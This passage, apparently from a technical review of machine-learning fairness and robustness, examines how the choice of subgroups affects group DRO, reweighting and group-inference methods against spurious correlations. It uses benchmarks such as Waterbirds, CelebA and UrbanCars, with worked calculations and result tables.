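Grouping by $s$, by $y$, by $a$, by $(y, s)$ or at random leaves the divergence at 0.527, while grouping by $y$, $a$ and $s$ together brings it to zero. Alloula and colleagues report these figures, which are $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, Q)$ in natural logarithms, but they write the formula as $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, U)$. That formula gives 0.344 for the training data and 0.098 for equally weighted $(y, a)$ groups. The ordering of these groupings is the same either way, but the formula as written doesn't reproduce the values in the table.

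A simpler measure is the share of the data that one would have to replace to reach balance (the total variation distance). It is 37.5% for the training data, 17.1% after equal weighting of the $(y, a)$ groups, and zero after weighting all eight. Alloula and colleagues use this distance to relate the divergence to errors. By a standard inequality, the error on balanced data is at most the training error plus $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds with the divergence in either direction. But with a divergence of 0.527, the bound allows an error 51 points above the training error, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The bound therefore can't predict how badly a network will do, although the groupings with lower bounds also did better in the experiments.

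### What is left after reweighting by label and attribute

The 17.1% that remains comes from $s$. Examples where $a$ does not match the label are four times as common at $s = 1$ as at $s = 0$, so raising their weight also raises the weight of $s = 1$, to 63% of the total. After the reweighting, $a$ is still informative within each value of $s$, matching the label in 73% of the examples with $s = 0$ and in 36% of those with $s = 1$. A network that recognised $s$ could gain by following $a$ when $s = 0$ and reversing it when $s = 1$.

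Alloula and colleagues describe this as an unwanted correlation between $s$ and $y$. In the proportions above, $s$ is still independent of the label overall and correlates with it only among examples that share a value of $a$. Adding $s$ to the grouping removes this correlation. The average gain was small (79.2% against 77.9%, with standard deviations of one to two points), but there was a gain on the digits.

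Across the 15 groupings tested with the reweighting methods, the divergence correlated strongly with performance, with a coefficient between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value depending on the dataset and method. But the divergences for group DRO are clustered around three values, with six groupings at 0.527, eight between 0.113 and 0.118, and one at zero. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between groupings that separate the misleading examples and groupings that don't. That distinction is useful, but the data can't show whether a divergence of 0.3 would give results halfway between the two.

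The best grouping depends on the training method as well as the shortcut, and the methods that change the model benefit from different groupings than the reweighting methods do. Grouping by $a$ alone did nothing for the reweighting methods, but it raised the AUC of domain-independent learning by 0.07 on the X-rays. This is probably because each final classifier then trains only on patients with a pacemaker or only on patients without one, so it can't use the pacemaker to tell sick from healthy. Grouping by $s$ consistently hurt the methods that change the model, by up to 0.14 for CFair on the digits.

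### A test distribution known in advance

The calculation requires knowing exactly how the test data differ from the training data. Alloula and colleagues knew this because they set the proportions in both, but they acknowledge that a developer rarely would know it. They also assume that only the proportions of the eight combinations change. If the pacemakers at a new hospital looked different, the divergence would not reflect that difference.

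The design was also unfavourable to grouping by $s$, and real data may not be. Both values of $s$ were equally common, so sampling them equally changed nothing. If only 10% of the training patients were women but half of future patients would be, sampling the sexes equally would correct a real difference between the two populations, and it might help even if a shortcut remained. The experiment covers only bias from a spurious correlation. It leaves out other kinds that Alloula and colleagues name, such as too few examples of a group, a disease that looks different in different patients, and labels that annotators assign differently across groups.

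Within that setting, the pattern also held with a weaker correlation, where $a$ matched the label in 77.5% of examples instead of 87.5%, and with 60,000 digits instead of 7,000. The choice of groups also affected the success of Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first one misclassified. It needs groups only to choose settings on validation data, but its success still depended on which groups were used.

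They advise looking for the cause of a gap before training on it, and leaving the model alone when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the bias. The second piece of advice may be too cautious. In these experiments, a useless grouping lowered worst-group accuracy across $s$ by about a point, while a useful one raised it by seven to nine points. Adding the bystander to a grouping that already had the right attribute did no harm. A developer with a few plausible attributes on record could reasonably cross them all with the label, though the number of groups doubles with each two-valued attribute.

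### A stand-in for the right attribute

Often the records omit the attribute that drives the shortcut but include a closely related one. Sagawa and colleagues tested this case on CelebA by replacing gender with "wearing lipstick". They also added four attributes they regarded as distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Five binary attributes and a binary label make $2^6 = 64$ groups. They trained group DRO on all 64, with the strong penalty on large parameters, and evaluated the model on the original four groups.

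| Training | Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups |
|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, 64 groups without gender | 78.9% |
| Group DRO, four groups with gender | 86.7% |

Group DRO kept 84% of its gain over ERM with the imperfect groups. (The 37.8% is the figure for ERM under the strong penalty. ERM's best tuned score was 47.8%, and against that the share is about 80%.)

Using lipstick as a proxy for gender puts women who wear none in the same groups as men. Suppose that 20% of the 22,880 blond women in the training set wear no lipstick and that none of the blond men wear any. The "blond, no lipstick" group would then contain 4,576 women and 1,387 men. Most of the group would still be women, but men would make up 23% of it, compared with only 6% of all blond people in the training set, so putting weight on this group would raise their influence about fourfold.

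The test changed both the proxy and the distractors, so it doesn't show which caused the eight-point loss. Its proxy, lipstick, also seems close to the real attribute, gender, because the two are strongly associated in photographs of celebrities. A developer whose only proxy was "smiling" would probably get much worse results.

### Groups that mix the correlation

The lipstick groups worked because some of them still had an unusually large share of misleading examples. Zhou, Ma and colleagues studied groupings where no group has such a share in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021). They call a partition of the data clean if every group corresponds to one pair $(y, a)$, and imperfect if the groups contain several such pairs in proportions that no reweighting of the groups can balance.

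They illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In the first, every example with $a = 1$ has the label $y = 1$, while those with $a = 0$ are split evenly between the labels. In the second, every example with $a = 0$ has the label $y = 0$, while those with $a = 1$ are split evenly. If both values of $a$ are equally common in each group, then $a$ matches the label in 75% of each group and of any mixture of the two. Each group contains the exceptions missing from the other, but also has a perfect correlation of its own. Giving the first group more weight teaches the model that $a = 0$ can go with $y = 1$, but also that $a = 1$ always means $y = 1$.

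The same condition explains the results for $s$. When the labels are equally common and so are the attribute values, reweighting can remove the correlation between $a$ and the label only if $a$ predicts the wrong label for at least half of the examples in some group. In the groups defined by $s$, $a$ predicts the wrong label for at most 20% of the examples in any group.

Zhou and colleagues built such a partition of CelebA with two groups. The first contained 65,487 dark-haired men, 22,880 dark-haired women and all 22,880 blond women. The second contained 48,749 dark-haired women, 1,387 dark-haired men and all 1,387 blond men. Blond men make up 2.7% of the second group, so a method that put all its weight on that group would still train on few of them, and on no blond women.

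For MultiNLI, they split the negation words into two lists ("nobody" and "nothing"; "no" and "never") and made three groups. One group had no negation words, and each of the other two combined contradictions that used one list with entailments and neutral pairs that used the other. Their third dataset is a corpus of 100,000 tweets, each labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The attribute is the variety of English, as predicted by another classifier, and the imperfect partition groups tweets by variety alone, ignoring the label. They scored every model on the clean groups, whichever groups they had used in training, and the table shows worst-group accuracy.

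| Data | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO lost nearly all of its advantage over ERM. Equal sampling did no better, reaching 44.2% on CelebA and 26.1% on the tweets. Alloula and colleagues call the way Zhou and colleagues constructed their groups somewhat unrealistic, and nobody would divide CelebA like this by accident. The tweets are a fairer test, since it is easy to record an attribute and forget to cross it with the label. The same omission left group DRO with no gain when Alloula and colleagues grouped by $a$ alone.

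Group-conditional DRO, the remedy in the last column, weights individual examples as well as groups. Within each group, it gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses, selecting a smaller fraction of examples from larger groups. Examples where the cue misleads tend to have high losses, so the method can give them more weight even within a mixed group. On MultiNLI, Zhou and colleagues found that it gave more weight to pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, while group DRO concentrated on the large group without negation words.

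Zhou and colleagues' method recovered most of the lost worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% with group DRO to 89.3%. On the tweets, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 72.0%, and worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 6.7 points). They also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on clean validation groups, so someone still had to record the right attribute for part of the data. The method gives extra weight to examples with high loss, which does harm when the loss is high because the label is wrong.

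### Examples that belong to two groups

Even with the right attribute, an example may not fit neatly into one group. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contain both land and water. They replace the single group label with a probability for each group. A classifier trained on a small set with attribute annotations estimates $\hat{P}(a \mid x_i)$, the probability that image $i$ has attribute value $a$. The image then belongs to the group $(y_i, a)$ with weight $r_{ig} = \hat{P}(a \mid x_i)$, and to groups with any other label with weight zero. The method minimises

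$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i r_{ig}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i r_{ig}$$

If the classifier assigns a 60% probability to a landbird standing on land, 60% of the bird's loss counts towards the group of landbirds on land and 40% towards the group of landbirds on water. When every probability is 0 or 1, the method is the same as ordinary group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

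To isolate the effect of the probabilities, Ghosal and Li trained group DRO on the same classifier's best guesses. When the whole validation set had attribute annotations, using probabilities instead of best guesses raised worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds and from 88.6% to 90.0% on CelebA. When only 5% of that set had annotations, it raised worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 87.5% to 89.4% on CelebA. Probabilities gave no gain on CelebA when the attribute classifier was trained a different way.

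These comparisons show that probabilities help when the group labels are guesses, but they provide less evidence about scenes that are truly ambiguous. The relevant comparison for those scenes is with group DRO trained on the dataset's own group labels, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. The differences of 0.3 and 1.3 points are within the variation between runs, so mixed backgrounds are probably not much of a problem in the standard version of Waterbirds.

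Ghosal and Li illustrated the effect of guessing with 4,000 synthetic points that had one core feature and one spurious feature, with 95% of the points in the majority groups. They trained an attribute classifier on only 100 points, and it tended to be uncertain about points from the minority groups. When they forced it to choose one attribute value for each point, some of those points landed in the wrong group, and worst-group accuracy was 82.8%. When they kept its probabilities instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.8%.

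### Wrong annotations

Errors in the attribute annotations do more harm when the minority is smaller. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues deliberately assigned between 1% and 50% of the training examples to the wrong $(y, a)$ group but left the class labels unchanged. Group DRO and equal sampling got worse once the error rate passed 10%, but they still outperformed ERM. With half the annotations wrong, the worst accuracy across $s$ was 74.1%, compared with 77.9% for correct annotations and 70.5% for ERM. The methods that change the model were more sensitive to annotation errors and often performed worse than ERM at every noise level.

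The divergences that Alloula and colleagues calculated for noisy groups understate the effect of random annotation mistakes. For equal sampling, the divergence rises from 0.113 to 0.116 with 10% noise and to 0.131 with 25%. These figures match a calculation in which 10% or 25% of each recorded group is drawn at random from the whole training set and the rest are true members. Random annotation mistakes would contaminate the minority groups more than this, because the majority groups are large and even a low error rate moves many of their examples into the minority groups.

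Take 1,000 training examples with the proportions used in the experiment. The attribute matches the label in 875 and misleads in 125. If annotators record the wrong attribute value for 10% of them at random, the recorded minority contains about 112 true members and 88 examples from the majority, so only 56% of it is correct. At 25%, only 30% is correct, and no weighting of the groups can balance the data any longer. In general, if the true minority makes up a share $m$ of the data and annotators err at a rate $\varepsilon$, the correct share of the recorded minority is

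$$\frac{m(1-\varepsilon)}{m(1-\varepsilon) + (1-m)\,\varepsilon}$$

which drops below one half when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $m$. Here $m$ is 12.5%, which fits the decline that Alloula and colleagues saw above 10%.

In Waterbirds, $m$ is only 5%. If someone annotated the backgrounds with 90% accuracy, the group recorded as waterbirds on land would contain about 50 of its 56 true members and 106 waterbirds that were on water, so about two thirds of the smallest group would be wrong. Even an attribute classifier with 90% accuracy is therefore a poor basis for hard group labels on this dataset.

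Errors in the class labels can be easier to tolerate if a small part of the data is clean. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to learn a weight for each training example. When the researchers flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the data without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave almost no weight to the mislabelled minority examples. They did not change the labels in the group-labelled set, so the experiment doesn't test errors in the group annotations.

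## Several shortcuts and the number of groups

Crossing every recorded attribute with the label works for two or three attributes, but each further attribute multiplies the number of groups:

$$m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}_1| \times |\mathcal{A}_2| \times \cdots \times |\mathcal{A}_k|$$

Two classes and ten two-valued attributes make $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ groups. A dataset the size of the Waterbirds training set (4,795 images) would have about 2.3 images per group on average. If the attributes are shortcuts, the images will be unevenly spread. Suppose each attribute independently agrees with the label in 95% of examples. The 112 groups where at most two attributes disagree with the label would hold about 4,740 of the images. The remaining 55 would be spread over the other 1,936 groups, so nearly all of those groups would be empty.

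An empty group has no loss, so group DRO can't take it into account. If a group has only two images, a network can memorise both and still misclassify new ones. The size adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ doesn't help much. With $C = 2$ it adds 1.41 to the loss of a group of two, compared with 0.27 for the smallest Waterbirds group, so size alone would largely decide which group counts as the worst. If any group is empty, discarding examples until all groups are the same size would leave no data.

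Worst-group accuracy also becomes mostly noise. With two test images per group, a classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group would get both images wrong in about 20 of the 2,048 groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. A classifier that is right 99% of the time in every group would probably score 50%.

The number of examples per group matters, not the number of groups. When Sagawa and colleagues divided CelebA into 64 groups, the groups averaged more than 2,500 images each, and group DRO kept most of its advantage.

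### Two cues in one photograph

Until 2023, most benchmarks had a single shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). The shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Crossing the two classes with the two types of background and two types of object gives eight groups.

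In the training set, each cue independently matches the label 95% of the time. For each type of car, both cues match the label in 90.25% of images, only the background does not match in 4.75%, only the object does not match in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With about 8,000 training images, neither cue matches the label for roughly ten cars of each type.

Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it reflects only the groups where both cues mislead. They instead report how far accuracy falls below its level on data like the training set when the background misleads, when the object misleads, and when both do.

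| Training | Cues recorded | Accuracy on familiar data | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none for training | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the group labels included only the background, group DRO relied less on the background and more on the object than ERM did. Including only the object had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Accuracy on cars with two misleading cues still rose from about 28% to 40%, so a developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have seen an improvement.

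Li and colleagues also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Overlaying a similar watermark on every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on restyled images, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture, seemed to increase reliance on the watermark, but the evidence is a difference of three out of 50 carton test images.

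### Why weakening one cue can strengthen another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. Training on images where a cue is random (for example, each car pasted onto a random background) teaches the model to ignore that cue. Each property the model still uses adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right class. If a property points to the right class with probability $p$, it changes the evidence by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

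Suppose the car's shape indicates the correct class 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.20) and each cue does so 95% of the time (2.94). The table gives the total log-odds for cars whose shape indicates the correct class. The model answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Cars | Both cues in use | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither cue misleads | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
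| only the background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| only the object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Randomising the background makes the model fail on cars where only the object cue points to the wrong class, because the background had been cancelling it out. The lowest total still rises, and Alavi proves that randomising another cue always raises it in this model. The model gets all these groups right once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined, so not every cue needs to be randomised.

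Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The theory was less exact for networks trained on small pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues. Under the theory, randomising another cue should not have affected groups whose misleading cues had all been randomised already, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

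### Results from 2026

UrbanCars is no longer as hard as it looked in 2023, at least for methods that know both cues. Alavi trained the same kind of network with several methods:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.9% |
| Training on exact edits of the cues | 94.1% |
| Training on edits made by a generative model | 72.0% |

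Exact edits are possible only because researchers assembled the images from separate parts. The generative model often left the cue in place. Across the datasets, only 14% to 43% of its background edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background.

Recording all the cues helps less when there are four. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures, each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time, so the expected number of the 8,000 training images with four misleading cues is $8{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05$. Group DRO scored 34.4% on its worst group, and last-layer retraining scored 43.6%. Randomising the cues by exact edits gave 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

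Extra cues can also cause the edited-image test to miss shortcuts. With eight cues, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A search based only on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's confidence revealed all eight.

Naming the cues may not be enough to remove them from an existing network. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, fitted a linear classifier to the unchanged features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It scored 38.7% on the worst UrbanCars group where both cues mislead. PRISM, which asks a language model to guess the cues and then removes them from the features, scored 3.2%. Even when given the two correct cues, it reached only 17.7%. Judging from the scores, each group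 has about 62 test images, so the drop from 38.7% to 17.7% is 13 images, which is probably too many to be chance.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for background and object overlap in CLIP's features (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other. They also suspect that removing several directions destroys class information. Their own method, which needs class labels but no description of the cues, reached 81.2%.

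### More groups, more classes and late cues

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, compared eight robust training methods on datasets with 4 to 16 groups. They built two of the datasets. SpuCoAnimals has two kinds of bird and two kinds of dog, each tied to a background, and SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene, each tied to a kind of object that an image generator added.

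The gap below is the difference between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the published scores of the eight methods.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Average gap | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 3.4 points | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 6.9 | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 12.7 | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 13.0 | 67.1% | 75.1% |
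| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 15.1 | 65.5% | 78.2% |

Joshi, Xue and colleagues describe the growth with the number of groups as almost linear, though these scores change a lot from four groups to eight and only a little after that. They acknowledge that the comparison can't be controlled, because changing the number of groups also changes how hard the task and the cues are.

It is still plausible that when each class has several small groups, no single choice of settings suits them all. Group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size, and sampling the groups equally did better than group DRO on four of the five datasets.

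Raising worst-group accuracy reduced average accuracy more when there were more classes. On SpuCoAnimals, Just Train Twice scored 57.4% on its worst group and 83.6% on average, while group DRO scored 67.1% and 75.1%. On UrbanCars, which has the same number of groups but half as many classes, worst-group and average accuracy were almost unrelated.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues also varied how early a network learns the cue. In one version of SpuCoSun the sports object was always a golf ball. In the other it could be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. The worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 63.5% with the early cue to 55.8% with the late one. With a late cue, the method's first, briefly trained network still relies partly on the core feature, so its mistakes identify the minority groups less reliably. Group DRO, which was given the true groups,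 scored about 65% on both versions. But EIIL, another method that infers its groups, did no worse with the late cue.

### Combinations missing from training

Even a very large dataset will lack some combinations, because their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of missing combinations using photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task was to name the object's shape. Each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training, but in all six in the test.

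| Colours per shape in training | Share of test combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% |

Accuracy was close to the share of combinations seen in training, as it would be if the network were right on all of those and wrong on the rest. Reweighting can't fix this, because a missing group has no examples to weight. A method by Tsirigotis and colleagues did much better (80.5% with three colours), but their own experiments indicate that the gain came from pretraining the network on the images without labels, not from the way the method corrects for the cue.

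The results on Waterbirds are similar. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) removed one group at a time from the training and validation data and averaged the results. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% to 42.3%, slightly below ERM's 43.0%. The paper's own method fell less, from 86.0% to 78.7%.

It predicts the missing group from the others by assuming that class and background each contribute separately to how an image looks:

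$$\log p(x \mid y, a) = -E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a) - \log Z(y, a)$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are functions learned from the data, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no waterbirds on land (WL) are available, the three other groups determine their distribution, because the unwanted terms cancel:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{WL}) = \log p(x \mid \text{WW}) + \log p(x \mid \text{LL}) - \log p(x \mid \text{LW}) + \text{constant}$$

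(The first letter stands for the bird and the second for the background.) The method trains a classifier of the same additive form and then adjusts its output for the missing groups, without estimating these distributions directly.

If the assumption holds, the number of groups needed grows slowly with the number of attributes. With ten two-valued attributes and two classes, 12 of the 2,048 groups could be enough. These are one starting group and the 11 groups that differ from it only in class or in one attribute. The method still requires every attribute to be recorded and every value of each attribute to appear somewhere in training.

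The assumption can also fail. For example, a chest drain removes the air that collapsed the lung, so it probably changes how the collapse looks. On NICO++, with 360 groups, the method scored 40.3% against 35.3% for ERM, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. On a version of CelebA with three extra attributes, it led the next best method by 28.9 points.

### Coarse or fine groups

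A developer can avoid empty groups by recording fewer attributes, but a coarse group may hide a subclass on which the model fails. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their network for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 when the patients with the condition had a chest drain, and 0.77 when they did not.

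Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on a subclass that makes up 90% of a group, and 40% accuracy on the subclass that makes up the other 10%. Its accuracy on the whole group is 89.5%, which hides the failure on the smaller subclass. Measuring that subclass separately would reveal the problem even with 64 test images, where the standard error is about six points. But it is hard to know which subclass to measure. *Sebra* (2025) points out that even "background" covers several attributes, including lighting, sky and terrain.

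Finer groups rarely did harm in the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, but those experiments combined only three binary properties. A sensible compromise is to use finer groups for evaluation than for training, because a tiny training group can distort the model, while a noisy test score can at least lead someone to collect more data.

### Overlapping subgroups

Letting groups overlap, as in the fine version of CivilComments, also limits their number. Crossing the label with each of ten attributes separately gives only 40 groups, which would average about 1,200 images each in a dataset of 4,795 images.

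Groups defined by the class and a single shortcut can miss failures that occur when several shortcuts mislead at once. For example, a classifier for UrbanCars might rely on the background and the nearby object when they agree, and use the car itself only when they disagree. On data like the training set, it would correctly classify 95% of urban cars on country backgrounds, because 95% of them have an urban object beside them. It would also correctly classify 95% of urban cars with country objects. But it would misclassify every urban car that has both a country background and a country object.

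Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named a similar problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A classifier can treat men and women equally, and two races equally, while treating women of one race badly. Their remedy is to require fairness for every subgroup in a large class $\mathcal{G}$, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. For false positives, the condition on each subgroup $S$ is

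$$P(x \in S,\, y = 0) \times \big|\mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FP}(S)\big| \le \gamma$$

where $\mathrm{FP}$ is the overall false positive rate, $\mathrm{FP}(S)$ is the rate within the subgroup and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. Training alternates between a learner, which fits the classifier, and an auditor, which searches for the subgroup that breaks the condition most. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice the auditor relies on heuristics.

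*Multicalibration* (2018), by Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within each subgroup. For example, among the members of any subgroup who receive a prediction of 30%, about 30% should be positive. The algorithm finds a subgroup and a prediction level where the prediction doesn't match the true rate, shifts those predictions towards that rate, and repeats until no large errors remain.

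Checking many subgroups costs less data than one might expect. Ten two-valued attributes define $K = 3^{10} = 59{,}049$ overlapping subgroups, because a subgroup can fix each attribute at either value or ignore it. By a standard bound, the measured accuracy of all of them is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability $1 - \delta$ if each has at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

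test examples. For an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, this is 734 examples per subgroup, only four times the 184 needed to check a single one. But 4,795 images with evenly split attributes would provide that many only for subgroups that fix at most two attributes. The guarantees therefore say little about small subgroups. In the condition of Kearns and colleagues, the size of the subgroup multiplies the gap, so a subgroup with 0.1% of the examples can fail completely without exceeding a tolerance of 0.001.

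Both approaches also require someone to choose the class of subgroups. It can't contain every possible subset of the data, because one subset is the classifier's mistakes, where its accuracy is always 0%. Subgroups based only on the spurious attribute aren't enough either. On the Waterbirds training data, a model that ignores the bird and predicts an 85.2% chance of a waterbird on water and 1.6% on land is perfectly calibrated for both backgrounds. To detect that shortcut, the subgroups must also depend on the bird's shape.

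## Finding groups when the attribute is not recorded

Developers can build crossed or overlapping subgroups only from recorded attributes, but most datasets include just class labels. Several methods try to estimate the missing groups from the images, the labels and the behaviour of a network trained on them.

### Treating errors as the minority

Just Train Twice needs only images and class labels as training data. It first trains a network with ERM, under a penalty strong enough to stop the network from memorising the rare examples, and lists the training images the network still gets wrong. It then trains a second network with more weight on the listed images. The first stage splits the training images into "listed" and "not listed" but does not identify what the listed images have in common.

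The method assumes that the first network relies on the cue and little else, so that it fails mainly where the cue misleads. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a method paper from June 2026, turns this into a formula. Suppose the attribute matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the network's answer follows the attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$. The share of its errors that are true minority examples is then

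$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the network's errors, although they are only 5% of the data. This share drops quickly as the network follows the cue less closely, to 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 32% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Real networks fail on the minority groups less uniformly than assumed in the formula. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a slightly altered copy of Waterbirds, Just Train Twice selected about 95% of the waterbirds on land, 37% of the landbirds on water, and 5% of the two majority groups. At the sizes of the standard training set, that is roughly 53, 68 and 228 images, so about two thirds of the selected images would be majority examples. If each selected image counted 20 times, the minority groups' share of the training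 data would rise from 5% to about 22%. No multiplier could raise it above about 35%, their share of the selected images.

The misclassified examples also include ones that are mislabelled or have been tampered with, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that methods of this kind give tampered examples extra weight along with the real minority. A developer can reasonably check a list of a few hundred images before the second round of training on a dataset the size of Waterbirds, but this is much less practical for CelebA, where 5% of the majority groups would be thousands of faces.

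### Clustering the features

GEORGE also starts with an ERM network, but uses its features instead of its errors. The developer clusters the features of all training images separately within each class, then runs group DRO with the clusters in place of attribute values. The developer can choose the number of clusters using a standard score for how well separated they are, without knowing how many values the attribute takes.

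Clustering relies on the assumption that the attribute separates images of the same class more clearly than anything else in the network's features. In the Waterbirds experiment of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, the smallest cluster contained 93% of the waterbirds on land, but also about an eighth of the majority examples. Even if that eighth refers only to waterbirds on water, the cluster would hold 132 of them and 52 waterbirds on land, the group it is supposed to isolate.

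GEORGE works well when the spurious cue dominates. On a five-class version of the coloured digits, where colour matched the class 99.5% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0% for ERM, 76.4% for GEORGE and 78.5% for group DRO. On CelebA, GEORGE reached only 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO. Faces of people with the same hair colour differ in many ways besides gender, and some of those differences probably separate the features better than gender does.

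### Searching for an error-prone split

Another approach is to search for the grouping on which a model performs worst. AGRO trains two models against each other. One assigns the training examples to groups to maximise the loss of the worst group, and the other learns the task with group DRO on those groups. If the first model could assign examples freely, it would put every misclassified example into one group, the same set that Just Train Twice already identifies. The assigning model therefore has to use features of the examples, which assumes that the examples a model fails on have recognisable features in common.

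EIIL starts from a reference model that already relies on the cue. It looks for the division of the data into two parts between which the relation of the model's predictions to the label changes most. Usually this comes out as a majority part, where the cue works, and a minority part, where it doesn't. The developer then trains a new model by invariant learning, which favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every group:

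$$P(y \mid \Phi(x), g) = P(y \mid \Phi(x), g') \quad \text{for all groups } g, g'$$

where $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features the model extracts.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that inferred groups must meet for group invariant learning to remove a spurious correlation. The derivation assumes that the core feature and the cue are independent once the label is known.

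The "falsity exposure" criterion requires that any function of the spurious features that predicts the label have a different relation to the label in different groups. A split can violate this when a dataset has two spurious cues. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of the examples and a small patch in the corner matches it in 80%, independently of each other. A reference model that uses both cues will follow colour when they disagree, because colour is the better predictor. The majority group then contains the examples where colour matches the label, and the minority group contains the rest. But the patch matches the label in 80% of both groups, so invariant learning penalises colour and accepts the patch as a stable feature. Group DRO has much the same weakness, which is why the UrbanCars models relied more on the object beside the car when only the background was recorded.

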